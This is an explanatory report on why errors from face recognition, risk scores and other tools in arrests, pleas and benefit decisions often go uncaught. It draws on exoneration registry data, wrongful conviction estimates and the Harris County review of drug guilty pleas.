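# Where AI errors in coercive state decisions are least likely to be caught

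## How errors in state decisions come to light

Governments increasingly rely on software when they arrest, prosecute, detain, deport or fine people, cut their benefits or collect debts from them. Police search photo databases with face recognition, courts consult computed risk scores, and benefit agencies use software to compare tax records with payments. Some of the output is wrong, and whether anyone finds out depends largely on who looks at the case afterwards, when they look, and what information they have.

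Suppose a face recognition program matches a camera image to the wrong man. If he is charged with murder, his lawyers will usually have months and some money to investigate, and a jury will want proof that he was there, so there are several chances to discover the error. If he is charged with stealing a pair of socks, prosecutors may offer him a sentence of time served within a week, and if he pleads guilty to go home, nobody will check the match again.

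In a Cleveland murder case, a regional intelligence office ran surveillance footage through Clearview AI's facial recognition software, which led police to Qeyeon Tolbert. Police left the search out of the affidavit they used to get a warrant for Tolbert's apartment. The trial judge excluded key evidence because of that omission, according to The Record's *Prosecutors say they can't obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence*. Prosecutors appealed, as the ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief* notes. The concealment came to light, but nobody has shown that the match was wrong.

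The Appeal's *Is This The Guy?* describes a man who took a package of socks from a New York store in February 2018 and pulled a box cutter on a guard. Police ran stills through face recognition, and a detective texted one of the resulting photos to the guard, the only witness, asking, "Is this the guy?" The guard said he believed it was. Police arrested a man the article calls Andre, who said he had been elsewhere at the time, according to a Wired story listed in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. His lawyers asked for a hearing on the identification and for information about the software. Police resisted, saying that the guard already knew Andre from earlier visits and that the match was only a lead. On the day of trial, prosecutors offered to reduce the felony charge to a misdemeanor with time served. Andre, who had spent several months in jail, took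 the deal, and the dispute about the match was never resolved.

Both arrests were coercive decisions, in which the state takes a person's liberty, money, status or benefits without consent. An AI error is a false match, score, flag or statement that an AI system produces and someone uses in a decision about a person. An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines the decision, whether or not it uses machine learning, such as a program that calculates a debt and sends out the demand.

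AI errors take four forms. A wrong identification picks out the wrong person, such as through a false face match. A wrong score misstates a measure such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A wrong inference is a false conclusion drawn from records that may be accurate, for instance that a claimant hid income when two databases count income over different periods. False generated text is an untrue statement written by a language model, such as a description in a police report of an event that never happened.

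Some errors are much easier to notice than others. A person wrongly placed at the scene of a crime knows they were not there, but nobody can tell from their own experience that their risk score should have been a four instead of a seven. Garrett, Carriquiry and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights*, point to typing errors in the data behind such scores. They also cite reports that officials in Broward County, Florida, spent years assessing defendants awaiting trial with a version of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, that was meant for parole.

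### The checks in a criminal case

A check is any step at which someone could notice an error. In a US criminal case, the police are the first check. They can compare the images themselves, look for other evidence, or ask the suspect where he was. Many forces treat a face match as an investigative lead, which points them to a suspect but is not itself offered as evidence in court. The prosecutor then reviews the file and decides on charges. According to the Department of Justice's *Federal System*, federal cases go either to a preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether there is probable cause, or to a grand jury, which hears evidence in private. Probable cause is a low standard, and an unchallenged match plus a witness who agrees with it will often be enough.

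The defence lawyer is the first person to handle the case who has a reason to want the match to be wrong. How effectively the lawyer can challenge it depends on disclosure (discovery in US courts), in which the state gives information to the person it is acting against. Since *Brady v. Maryland* in 1963, US prosecutors have had a constitutional duty to hand over evidence that favours the defendant and could change the outcome. Garrett and colleagues warn that a defendant may still not learn that police used AI.

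Most cases never reach a trial. In a plea bargain, the defendant pleads guilty and the prosecutor in return drops or reduces charges or supports a lighter sentence. The judge asks whether the defendant understands the deal and enters it freely, but the hearing is routine. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) points out that nobody presents evidence at it. A plea can also come very early. In New York Courts' *Basic Steps in a Criminal Case*, a defendant who pleads guilty at the first hearing goes straight to sentencing and skips the stage at which the two sides exchange information.

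Courts have not settled how much of the *Brady* duty applies before a plea. Falk's *Brady Rights in a System of Pleas* traces the problem to *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), where the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors need not disclose impeachment evidence, which undermines a witness's credibility, before a defendant pleads. The Court left open whether they must disclose exculpatory evidence, which bears on guilt itself. The federal appeals courts for the First, Fourth and Fifth Circuits see no such duty, while those for the Seventh and Tenth have suggested that there is one. AI output is hard to sort into these two categories. A list of the other people the program proposed as matches looks exculpatory, but its record of false matches looks more like impeachment evidence, so a defendant might have no right to see that record before pleading. An American Bar Association task force has recommended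 access to discovery before any plea, according to NPR's *The vast majority of criminal cases end in plea bargains* (2023).

A trial can be a demanding check. As Neubauer and Thompson (2025) describe in *AI at Trial and on Appeal*, Canadian law requires the side that relies on a novel technology to first satisfy the judge that it is reliable and that the other side can fairly challenge it. They add that this check works only if the court knows that someone used AI. When a facial recognition match has served only as a lead, the jury may hear just from the witness who later picked out the same face.

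An appeal comes next, but it is a weaker check on facts than its reputation suggests. American appeal courts work from the trial record and ask whether the lower court followed the rules. They generally do not reweigh the evidence, and if nobody mentioned a face search at trial, the record contains nothing about it. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (Toglia, Helm and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 28 of the first 200 people cleared by DNA evidence in the US had won any relief on appeal. In the other cases the courts upheld the conviction, often citing "overwhelming" evidence of guilt.

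Plea agreements often include a promise not to appeal. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Hunter v. United States* that courts cannot enforce a promise not to appeal a sentence if doing so would leave a miscarriage of justice in place. The justices defined a miscarriage of justice as an obvious and egregious error that would bring the judicial system into disrepute. This exception helps people whose sentences are unlawful, but does little for someone who received a lawful sentence for a theft another person committed.

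The remaining way to catch an error is post-conviction review, in which a court, a special unit in a prosecutor's office or a body such as the Criminal Cases Review Commission in England and Wales reopens a closed case, normally because someone brings new evidence. A successful review ends in exoneration, the official clearing of a convicted person. Most convicted people in the US have no lawyer by this stage. The situation in Europe is not clearly better. In 132 of the 144 cases in *European exonerations*, no formal review body took part, and correction depended mainly on legal work in the individual case.

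### The checks in an administrative case

An agency that wants to recover a debt, stop a benefit or revoke a visa usually first sends the person a notice. The person can reply, ask the agency for an internal review, take the dispute to a tribunal (a less formal body than a court) and finally ask a court to examine the decision. The names and order of these steps vary by country.

The main difference from criminal cases is that the person affected has to start each check. A prosecutor reads the file and a judge holds a hearing whether or not the defendant does anything, but someone who receives a debt notice has to open it, understand it and answer before the deadline, usually without a free lawyer. If they don't respond or appeal in time, the notice becomes a final decision, known as a default decision. This can happen simply because the notice went to an old address. Later checks also tend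 to depend on earlier ones. In many systems, people can't go to the tribunal without first asking for internal review, so missing the first step rules out all the later ones.

A notice that states only a total gives its recipient almost nothing to dispute, and someone who filled in the forms honestly five years ago may doubt their memory. Internal review adds little if the reviewer runs the same program on the same records. Tribunals are a stronger check for people who get that far because they can often re-examine the facts, whereas courts mostly consider whether the agency acted lawfully.

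### A simple model of detection

Let *c* be the chance that a check catches an error that all the earlier checks have missed. A share of 1 − *c* gets past it. The share of errors that nobody ever catches is then the product over all *n* checks:

uncaught share = (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − cₙ)

Each *c* is itself a product, because a check has to take place before it can succeed:

c = (chance that the check happens) × (chance that it succeeds if it happens)

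The table follows 1,000 false matches through three checks. All the figures are invented.

| Check | Murder: catch chance | Murder: errors left | Theft: catch chance | Theft: errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police review | 0.3 | 700 | 0.3 | 700 |
| Defence investigation | 0.5 | 350 | 0.05 | 665 |
| Trial | 0.4 | 210 | 0 | 665 |

With the same software and the same police, 21% of errors go uncaught in the murder cases and 66.5% in the theft cases. The lawyers in the theft cases may be just as good but investigate less often. Suppose a lawyer's investigation exposes a false match 80% of the time. Lawyers in the murder cases, who have a 50% chance of catching an error, would then be investigating 62.5% of their cases. Those in the theft cases, who have a 5% chance, would be investigating 6.25%.

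Early checks also matter much more where later ones are rare. If better police review raised the chance of catching an error at that stage from 0.3 to 0.6, the share of errors that go uncaught would fall by 9 percentage points in the murder cases and by 28.5 in the theft cases.

The chance *c* refers to errors that have survived the earlier checks, and those are not a random sample of all errors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all false matches are obvious and half are close lookalikes, and that a reviewer with the two photos catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the lookalikes. That reviewer catches half of all errors. A second, equally good reviewer with the same photos has a catch chance of only 0.18, because most of the errors that remain are lookalikes. The two reviewers together therefore miss 41% of all errors, rather than the 25% they would miss if the second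 also caught half of what reached them.

Asking an eyewitness to confirm a face recognition match is weaker than an ordinary double check. The program searches for people who resemble the culprit, so a false match is likely to be someone the eyewitness could also mistake for the culprit. The guard in the Bronx case seemed to be a second source of evidence, but if he did not already know Andre, his answer rested partly on the same resemblance the program had found. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, also makes people more likely to confirm a false match. An alibi or a phone record is a better check because it does not depend on the match.

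### Error rates, detection rates and corrections

The number of known errors depends on both how often the system errs and the detection rate, which is the share of its errors that someone identifies as errors. Two agencies that each make 10,000 decisions could both have ten known mistakes, even if one made only those ten and the other made 500 and caught 2% of them.

Treating known errors as if they were all errors has produced misleadingly low error rates. In 2006 Justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%, a figure obtained by dividing known exonerations, almost all for murder or rape, by all felony convictions. Gross and colleagues call the claim silly, and they are right, because known exonerations include only the errors that somebody caught, and hardly anyone looks for errors in burglary or drug convictions.

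Their own study shows how much the discovery of errors depends on people looking for them. It followed 7,482 people sentenced to death in the US between 1973 and 2004, many of whom later had their sentences reduced to prison terms. Once the threat of execution was gone, the rate of exoneration fell to about one eighth of the rate under that threat (0.131, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.064 to 0.266). Resentencing removes the lawyers and the urgency without changing whether anyone is guilty. Some of the drop could reflect selection, if the strongest claims of innocence succeed before resentencing, but selection alone seems unlikely to explain a drop that large.

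Catching an error in one case doesn't necessarily lead to a system-level correction, which fixes the cause for everyone affected. A typing error in one defendant's file harms only that defendant, but the wrong COMPAS version in Broward County would have affected every defendant with a score, and getting one client released would not have helped the others. Resolving a single case can even hinder a system-level correction. When a prosecutor drops a charge or improves a plea offer to avoid a dispute over the software, the defendant benefits but the court learns nothing about the program. Garrett and colleagues note that lawyers need broad access to forensic and AI methods to find errors, but that judges have tended to grant it only after errors have come to light, often years after the conviction.

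Researchers cannot count uncaught errors directly, but they can estimate how often errors occur, how often decisions are checked, and how often those checks succeed. Exoneration records list only errors that eventually came to light, so they are better evidence of which cases get a second look than of how many errors there are. A bulk re-check covers every case in a group, whether or not anyone complained, and comes closest to a true error rate for that group. Court and workload statistics help estimate the chance that a check happens at all. Experiments in which researchers plant errors measure the chance that a check succeeds. Case reports can trace how a particular error got through, but only if the error surfaced. Official inquiries and lawsuits can force an agency to open its files, and are often the only way to learn that thousands of separate decisions went wrong for the same reason.

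## What exoneration records show, and what they miss

The National Registry of Exonerations, a project of three universities, is the main record of errors caught in American criminal cases. By the end of 2024 it listed 3,646 exonerations since 1989. No government keeps an official list, so most research on US wrongful convictions starts from this one.

### How a case gets onto the list

*Interpreting Registry Data*, from the National Registry of Exonerations, counts a case as an exoneration only if a court convicted someone, the evidence was later re-examined, and the person was then freed from every legal consequence of the conviction. Either an official with the authority to do so must have declared the person innocent, or the person must have received a full pardon, an acquittal or a dismissal of all related charges after new evidence of innocence appeared. That evidence doesn't have to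 be the stated reason for the decision, so a case that a prosecutor drops because a witness has died can still count.

An exonerated person has therefore not always been proved innocent. NYU School of Law's *Exoneration Common Usage Unintended Consequences* (2026), a conversation among former prosecutors, discusses an opinion in which a court faulted a district attorney's office for giving the "false impression" that all its cases were exonerations. Two of the speakers used to run conviction integrity units, teams in prosecutors' offices that re-examine the office's own convictions. They conclude that the word has no agreed definition. The list probably includes a few guilty people, but far more innocent people are missing from it.

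Many AI errors could never appear in the Registry. If police arrest a man on a false face match and release him a month later, he isn't listed, because no court convicted him. The Registry also excludes debts, benefit cuts and deportations. Andre, who took the plea deal in the sock theft case, would qualify only if new evidence of innocence emerged and a court threw out his misdemeanour conviction. Even then, the Registry would record zero years lost, because it counts from conviction to release and excludes the months he spent in jail beforehand.

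Registry staff attach dozens of codes to each case, for features such as a false confession or a guilty plea. They apply a code only when they have positive evidence for it, so a defendant whose case lacks the code for inadequate legal defence may still have had a terrible lawyer. The Registry warns users to treat many of its totals as undercounts.

### The figures for 2024 and 2025

The Registry had found 97 exonerations for 2025 when it published its latest report in April 2026, according to extracts in The Charles Smith Blog's *National Registry of Exonerations* (2026). That was the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013. The 2025 figure will rise as staff hear of more cases, just as the 2024 figure has risen from 147 to 158. In 31 of the 97 cases (32%), no crime had taken place. For example, a death might have been an accident, or the police might have planted the drugs.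 Officials had failed to disclose favourable evidence in 55 cases, according to Levy's *National Registry* (2026).

False or misleading forensic evidence contributed to 39 of the 2025 exonerations, or 40%, compared with 44 of 158, or 28%, the year before. The share rose even though the number of such cases fell, because other kinds of exoneration fell faster. Neither figure is a good measure of forensic work today, since exonerations can come decades after a conviction. One of the 39 people, Subramanyam Vedam, had spent more than 40 years in prison for a Pennsylvania murder when a court cleared him. His lawyers had found mistakes in the state's analysis of the victim's bullet wounds.

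The people exonerated in 2024 had lost an average of 13.5 years each, according to the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025), which covers the first 147 cases. Innocence organizations, which investigate prisoners' claims independently of the government, took part in 53 of those cases, and conviction integrity units took part in 62. They worked together on 22, so at least one of them took part in 93 cases, or 63%. The Registry can't say how many of these people would have been exonerated without that help. But the yearly number of exonerations without it has stayed fairly stable since 1989, so these newer organizations and units probably account for much of the growth in exonerations.

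### Which errors get a second look

Murder accounts for 39% of all exonerations on the list (1,410 of 3,659) and drug crimes for 17%. *Measuring Innocence* (Zalman and Norris, 2021), a review of published estimates of how often American courts convict innocent people, reports that homicide and rape together make up less than 2% of felony convictions. Misdemeanours made up 3.6% of exonerations in early 2020, and the 2024 report lists one misdemeanour exoneration, although millions of people face minor charges each year.

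There is a similar gap for guilty pleas. They accounted for 589 of the 2,836 exonerations on the list in August 2021, or 21%, but for more than 90% of all convictions. If the plea share is exactly 90%, a conviction at trial is about 34 times as likely to end in exoneration as a conviction by plea (79/10 divided by 21/90). The figure is rough, partly because trials were more common when courts convicted many of the people on the list.

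Zalman and Norris point out that innocent people may seldom plead guilty, or may do so regularly with almost nobody finding out, and the Registry's percentages alone can't show which is true. The way cases reach the Registry gives good reason to think that undetected cases explain much of the gap.

Reinvestigating a case takes years, and someone with a six-month sentence will be released before the work is under way. Some innocence organizations won't take cases with short sentences. When Zalman and Norris wrote, the California Innocence Project required applicants to have at least three years left to serve, and the Midwest Innocence Project required seven. People who have already served a short sentence may also prefer to move on.

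Reinvestigation also requires material to re-examine. A murder trial leaves a transcript, exhibits and often physical evidence that a laboratory can test again, whereas a guilty plea may leave only a thin file. Since nobody cross-examined the witnesses before the plea, investigators have less to compare with any new account.

Finally, someone has to reinvestigate the conviction, and whether that happens depends heavily on where the person was convicted. All 15 of Pennsylvania's exonerations in 2024 came from Philadelphia, where the district attorney's conviction integrity unit worked on eight of them. Courts in the rest of the state had very likely made mistakes too, and Vedam's case came from central Pennsylvania the following year. The US had 114 conviction integrity units in January 2026, according to the Registry's count, cited in NYU School of Law's *Squeezed from Both Sides* (2026),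 but some do very little. When New York Focus (2025) reviewed the records of New York State's 17 county units, nearly half had never supported an exoneration, while Brooklyn's had supported 42.

Drug crimes seem not to fit this pattern because they usually carry shorter sentences than murder. But drug exonerations tend to come in clusters, after a single discovery casts doubt on many convictions. Of the 105 drug exonerations in 2022, 99 came from Cook County, Illinois, where a police sergeant, Ronald Watts, and his officers had planted drugs and weapons on people. Another cluster came from Harris County, Texas, where laboratory results arrived after people had pleaded guilty to possession. If a city has no cluster, its police may be honest and its drug tests accurate, or nobody may have checked for misconduct or testing errors.

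The largest corrections may not appear in the Registry's main count. When the Registry launched in 2012, it left out more than 1,100 people cleared in mass exonerations after police scandals so that they would not skew its statistics, according to the Innocence Project's *New National Database Reveals Nearly 900 Exonerations*. It now lists group exonerations separately. The Brooklyn District Attorney's Office's *Post-Conviction Justice Bureau* claims more than 500 exonerations, but only 41 followed lengthy individual investigations. The other 468 were convictions that had relied on 14 police officers credibly accused of misconduct.

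Gross and colleagues' study of death sentences fits the same pattern. Of its 117 exonerations, 107 came while the person was still on death row and only 10 came after the sentence had been reduced, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *In a More Rational World, 4.1 Percent of People Sentenced to Death*.

Murder cases may produce more false convictions than other cases, since police are under pressure to solve them and the victim, who would be the best witness, is dead. Zalman and Norris treat a higher rate in homicide and sexual assault cases as an unproven hypothesis. Even if it is true, the difference would have to be enormous to explain why murder dominates exoneration records, which mostly reflect where people have looked for errors.

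### Estimates of the hidden total

To estimate how many wrongful convictions are never discovered, researchers need either a group of cases that were checked unusually thoroughly for errors or a method that doesn't depend on exonerations.

Gross and colleagues studied people sentenced to death, only 1.6% of whom had been exonerated. Some had left death row for ordinary prison terms, so the researchers used survival analysis, a method developed for medical studies in which some patients drop out early. They estimated that if everyone had stayed under threat of execution, 4.1% would have been exonerated after 21.4 years (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%). They call this a conservative estimate of the false conviction rate, since even death row lawyers miss some innocent clients.

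By that estimate, more than 200 innocent people sentenced to death since 1973 had not been cleared by 2014. Samuel Gross told the Death Penalty Information Center that most of them had been resentenced to life in prison "and then forgotten." The 4.1% rate doesn't apply to other prisoners. The share of innocent people could be higher among those sentenced to life from the start, because jurors tend to choose life when they have lingering doubts about guilt, as National Geographic points out.

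A more direct measure comes from Virginia. A serologist, who tested blood and other body fluids for the state crime laboratory, kept biological samples from cases prosecuted between 1973 and 1987, before DNA tests existed. Her colleagues did not keep samples. Years later the state could run DNA tests on hers whether or not the convicted person had ever complained, which removes the main source of bias in exoneration records.

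John Roman and colleagues at the Urban Institute, a research organization, analysed the results in 2012, and Zalman and Norris summarise their findings. The sample included 422 convictions for sexual assault, and tests gave a clear answer in 227. In 33 of those, the DNA was not the convicted person's and the result supported exoneration. That is 8% of all 422 convictions and 15% of the 227 with a clear answer. Using 8% means treating all 195 unclear cases as correct convictions, while using 15% means assuming that errors were as common among them as among the rest. In 2017 Kelly Walsh and colleagues, also at the Urban Institute, added information from courthouse files and arrived at 11.6%, which they called a possible upper bound.

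These alarming numbers come from the best-designed study of the group. But they describe sexual assault cases in one state, at a time when identifying a stranger often depended on a victim's memory and a crude blood test. Fewer than 10% of the homicides without a sexual assault gave a clear result, so the study provides little evidence about murder and none about theft or drugs.

In 2015 and 2016, Charles Loeffler and colleagues asked more than 2,500 men entering Pennsylvania's prison system which of their recent convictions were for crimes they had committed. According to Zalman and Norris, 6% made consistent and plausible claims of innocence after the researchers adjusted for implausible answers. The rate was lowest for drunk driving and theft and highest for rape. Prisoners may lie, or may object to the name of the charge rather than the facts, and men convicted of rape have strong reasons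 to deny it. But the results do undermine the idea that everyone in prison claims to be innocent. The method also reaches people who pleaded guilty, whom the death row and DNA studies mostly miss.

Bruce Spencer compared the views of judges and juries in 290 trials and used their disagreements to estimate how often each was wrong. He estimated that a jury has a 25% chance of convicting a defendant who should be acquitted. In the detection model, trials would therefore catch three quarters of the errors that reach them. But if only 5% of innocent defendants went to trial, trials would catch less than 4% of the errors in the whole group. Spencer did not intend his figures to apply beyond his sample, but at that trial rate even perfect trials would catch only 5% of the errors.

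### Cassell's lower estimate

A far lower figure comes from the law professor Paul Cassell, in *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate* (2018). Cassell put the rate for violent crimes between 0.016% and 0.062%, a range that includes the 0.027% Justice Scalia had cited. The calculation has three inputs:

- Courts wrongly convict in 0.5% of trial convictions.
- For every 80 wrongful convictions at trial there are 20 by guilty plea. Pleas made up 17% of exonerations at the time, and Cassell rounded this up to 20%.
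- Of every 100 convictions, 5 come from trials and 95 from pleas.

The share of plea convictions that are wrong is then 0.5% × (20/80) × (5/95), or about 0.0066%. The weighted average of the two error rates is (0.05 × 0.5%) + (0.95 × 0.0066%), or about 0.031%. Cassell halved and doubled that figure to get the range.

Zalman and Norris object that these inputs are mostly assumptions. Cassell borrowed the method from two other sceptics of high estimates, Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan, who had assumed an error rate of 5% in rape trials. He cut this to 0.5%, largely because DNA testing now clears many suspects before trial. That is a fair point about the kind of cases in the Virginia study, but it is much weaker for a robbery in which nobody left any DNA.

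The bigger problem is the second input, which assumes that pleas make up the same share of exonerations as of wrongful convictions. If mistaken pleas are harder to discover, the calculation makes them look rarer than they are. Cassell's figures imply that a trial conviction is 76 times as likely to be wrong as a plea conviction. The table applies the same formula with other assumptions.

| How often plea convictions are wrong, compared with trial convictions | Overall rate if 0.5% of trial convictions are wrong | Overall rate if 5% of trial convictions are wrong |
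| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/76 as often (Cassell) | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 1/10 as often | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Half as often | 0.26% | 2.6% |
| Equally often | 0.5% | 5% |

The overall rate can vary by a factor of more than 100, and exoneration records can't show which row is right. The Registry can't provide enough evidence for a 76-fold difference between plea and trial convictions. It is still reasonable to expect plea convictions to be more accurate, since many guilty people plead because the evidence against them is overwhelming. Gross himself has suggested that wrongful rape convictions are probably less common among pleas than after trials.

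Thomas (2018) replied to Cassell in *Where Have All the Innocents Gone?* with data from the North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission, a state body that reviews prisoners' claims. The commission had closed 1,498 claims of complete innocence over ten years. Thomas assumed that a quarter were true, which gives about 375 innocent people, and that 10% of innocent prisoners had never applied, which brings the total to 417. That is about 0.26% of the roughly 160,000 people sentenced to prison, and he offered a range of 0.125% to 0.5%.

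Cassell recalculated this as 0.045%, assuming that only a tenth of the claims were true and adding felons who had not gone to prison. Cassell and Thomas agree that many earlier estimates are too high. But Thomas's total is right only if nine out of ten innocent prisoners applied, which seems very optimistic. If only one in ten had, the same method would give 2.3%. For serious violent crimes, a rate between one and several percent seems more likely than Cassell's range, because the Virginia tests and the death row study are based on actual cases and involve fewer guesses. The uncertainty is much wider for felonies as a whole.

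### Convictions that none of the methods covers

None of these studies measures how often misdemeanour convictions are wrong. The death row study covers only the most severe sentences, the Virginia tests cover crimes that left biological evidence, and Loeffler and Thomas counted people who went to prison. Someone who pleads guilty to shoplifting and leaves with a fine, probation or time already served falls outside all of them. Cassell's method could in principle cover such cases, but it would need a figure for false guilty pleas, which nobody has.

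The same is true of felony pleas that end in probation. Police could use face recognition in any of these cases, and a match from a shop camera is especially likely to lead to a minor theft charge. Laboratory studies show that innocent participants will sometimes accept a plea deal, but Zalman and Norris note that such studies are meant to identify what influences that choice, not to estimate how many innocent defendants actually plead guilty.

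### Would an AI error appear in the Registry?

None of the contributing factors or case characteristics in the National Registry of Exonerations' coding guide mentions AI. The closest code is "DATA", in a field that records why police first suspected someone, and it covers any database search, including one an officer did by hand. If a witness had confirmed a false face match, the case would probably also be coded as mistaken witness identification, a code it would share with robbery and murder cases in which no computer played any part.

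The codes therefore can't show whether AI contributed to any of the listed convictions. Someone would have to read the case histories, which would help only if the use of the software had become known. If police never disclosed a face search, the history would omit it and begin with the witness.

Exonerations also take years. The people exonerated in 2024 had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison after their convictions. On that timetable, someone wrongly convicted in 2019 after a false face match would not get out until about 2032. Exoneration records should therefore show few or no such cases by 2026, whether the errors are rare or common.

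The Registry's count of these cases could stay small even after decades. Suppose, with invented figures, that false matches led to 1,000 wrongful convictions, 950 by plea and 50 at trial. If 10% of the trial convictions and 0.3% of the plea convictions eventually ended in exoneration, the Registry would gain about eight cases, and the other 992 people would keep their criminal records.

A continued absence of such cases would be stronger evidence for some crimes than for others. If the 2030s passed without a murder exoneration that involved a false match, even though lawyers had access to the search records, that would be good evidence that such errors are usually caught before a murder conviction. It would be almost no evidence about shoplifting cases. A single confirmed case would show that an AI error can get through every check up to conviction, but not how often this happens.

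## Closed cases re-checked in bulk

Bulk re-checks, which cover every case in a group, are the best available evidence on hidden errors because they don't depend on anyone suspecting a mistake first. In the detection model, a bulk re-check raises the chance of a check to 100%, so the chance of catching an error depends only on how good the check is.

Such reviews are rare because they require that someone kept the original material and that there is a better way to examine it than the one that produced the decision. The Virginia DNA tests met both conditions, but only for serious crimes. Two later re-checks covered much less serious cases: drug pleas in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, and findings of unemployment fraud in Michigan. The Texas errors came mostly from a chemical test, and the Michigan errors mostly from an automated decision system.

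### Drug pleas in Harris County

ProPublica's *Busted* describes the case of Amy Albritton, an apartment manager from Louisiana. In August 2010, Houston police searched her car and found a white crumb on the floor. An officer dropped a piece of it into a vial of pink liquid, which turned blue, indicating cocaine. Before her first hearing, a court-appointed lawyer told Albritton that she faced up to two years in prison, or 45 days in the county jail if she pleaded guilty. She said she was innocent but took the deal. She served 21 days and lost her job and the apartment that came with it. In February 2011, the police laboratory tested the crumb and found no illegal drug.

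The roadside test costs about $2. Its active chemical, cobalt thiocyanate, turns blue on contact with cocaine, but also with any of more than 80 other compounds, including some acne medicines and household cleaners. Nearly every US jurisdiction bars these tests as trial evidence and requires a laboratory analysis instead. That rule helps only people who go to trial, and 99.5% of Harris County's convictions for drug possession came from guilty pleas.

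Houston's laboratory was unusual because it kept testing drug samples after the plea, which no law required. James Miller, who managed its drug section, gave priority to evidence for upcoming trials, but his staff stored the samples from closed cases and tested them when they had time. The backlog was large, and some samples waited as long as four years.

Even a prompt test often made no difference. The laboratory sent its reports to the district attorney's office, but nobody there forwarded those from closed cases to the prosecutors who had handled them, so hundreds of negative results went unnoticed. A man named Jones pleaded guilty to drug possession in April 2008 and received 60 days in jail. The laboratory tested his pipe 13 days after the plea and found no cocaine, according to the National Registry of Exonerations. Michael McKelvey pleaded guilty three days after his arrest in June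 2009. That August, the state's own chemist cleared the substance, showing that he was innocent of the charge, but his case didn't reach the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals until nearly seven years later, in 2016.

The review began after an Austin American-Statesman reporter called Inger Chandler, who ran the district attorney's conviction integrity unit, in 2014. According to Medill on the Hill's *Texas county highlights U.S. plea bargaining problem* (2016), the reporter wanted to know why Texas courts kept reversing drug convictions after late laboratory results. Chandler's unit then went through drug cases dating back to 2004.

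### How many pleas were wrong

By July 2016 the unit had found 456 flawed cases. In 298 of them, people had pleaded guilty although the samples contained no illegal drug, according to a Houston Chronicle report in Brown Watch's *Houston Prosecutors Used Bootleg Drug Tests Taken by Cops*. In the rest, police had named the wrong drug or the wrong amount, or too little material remained to test.

ABA Journal's *298 Texas drug suspects pleaded guilty before lab tests* attributes all 298 pleas to roadside tests, but officers had also misidentified pills and other substances without testing them. BBC's *Why Harris County, Texas, leads the US in exonerations* reports that roadside tests accounted for only 39 of the county's first 73 drug exonerations. A smaller total of 212 mistaken pleas, also cited, comes from ProPublica's investigation.

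Courts had overturned 131 of the 298 convictions by July 2016, and about 100 others were still under review. In 29 cases nobody had asked a court for relief, because the defendant didn't want to pursue it or faced a legal obstacle. The Registry's annual counts of the county's drug exonerations reached a total of 131 only at the end of 2017, with 73 for 2014 and 2015 together, 48 for 2016 and 10 for 2017. The Texas Tribune's *Fewer exonerations in Texas' Harris County drove national rate lower too* (2018) reported that the supply of old cases was running down by then. More than three years after the review began, fewer than half of the known mistakes had become exonerations, even though each file had a laboratory report and prosecutors wanted to correct the record.

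Calculating an error rate from the 298 cases would require the number of pleas the laboratory checked. The laboratory received 22,000 drug submissions in 2007 alone, so mistaken pleas were probably a small percentage of the total. But before 2014, hardly anyone knew there were hundreds of them.

### Why they pleaded guilty

Many of the defendants were in jail because they couldn't afford bail, and a plea was the quickest way out. Natalie Schultz, a Houston defence lawyer, told the BBC about four homeless clients who said they were innocent but accepted short sentences against her advice. Carlos Matamoros, 19, spent ten days in jail over what an officer took to be a single Xanax pill. He pleaded guilty, and the laboratory cleared him a few days later.

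Others feared a much longer sentence. Barry Demings had just cleaned his car, and he later wondered whether the white speck in it was soap. He heard that he could get 30 years because of old convictions, and he pleaded guilty. Seven years later, the district attorney's office told him about the negative result.

Chandler believes most of the defendants thought they had real drugs but had bought fakes, which would be less troubling. L.J. Scott Jr., the chemist who developed the test, argued similarly that an innocent person probably wouldn't plead guilty. Albritton and Demings are counterexamples, but their accounts can't show how many of the 298 were like them. Even if Chandler is right, the finding matters for detection, because someone who believes the test is correct has no reason to challenge it.

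*Guilty until Proven Innocent*, a Quattrone Center study of field tests (Miller, Heaton and Sturges, 2023), found that people whose samples contained no drugs pleaded guilty an average of four days after arrest, compared with 22 days for people who did have drugs. At least part of this gap probably comes from selection, rather than from innocent people giving in sooner. An innocent defendant who held out for three weeks had a better chance of seeing the laboratory result and getting the case dismissed, and would then not be counted among the mistaken pleas.

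### The rule on laboratory results

In February 2015 the district attorney's office began waiting for the laboratory to confirm the drug before offering pleas to defendants who faced jail time. ProPublica's *Prosecutors in Portland change policy on drug convictions* reports that convictions fell markedly and dismissals rose sharply. The laboratory also cleared its backlog that July.

The rule had large exceptions. Prosecutors still accepted early pleas in misdemeanour cases, and in some felony cases where a jailed defendant could get probation. Chandler's reason was that people charged with misdemeanours might otherwise wait in jail longer than their sentence. That concern is legitimate, and defence lawyers said the felony rule had already lengthened some people's time in jail. But at least ten people who pleaded guilty to misdemeanours in 2015 were exonerated the next year. Releasing people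 while the laboratory does its tests, as the county's public defenders proposed, would avoid the choice between a long wait in jail and a false plea.

### Why other counties found so few

Harris County had 73 drug exonerations in 2014 and 2015, while the rest of the country had 20, according to Houston Press. Police elsewhere also used the tests. In the survey by Miller and colleagues, 16 of 18 prosecutors' offices allowed guilty pleas in drug cases without a laboratory test.

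The difference lies mainly in what happens after the plea. A 2013 federal survey found that about 62% of crime laboratories did not test drug evidence once the defendant had pleaded guilty. Chandler told the BBC that some places destroy the evidence as soon as they have a plea. A county that does this will find almost no mistaken drug pleas, even if it has many.

Prosecutors in Portland, Oregon, reviewed cases going back to 2009 and found only five wrongful convictions, in a county with roughly 2,000 drug possession convictions a year. But they looked just at samples that the state laboratory had already tested, so they could not find errors in samples that were never sent there.

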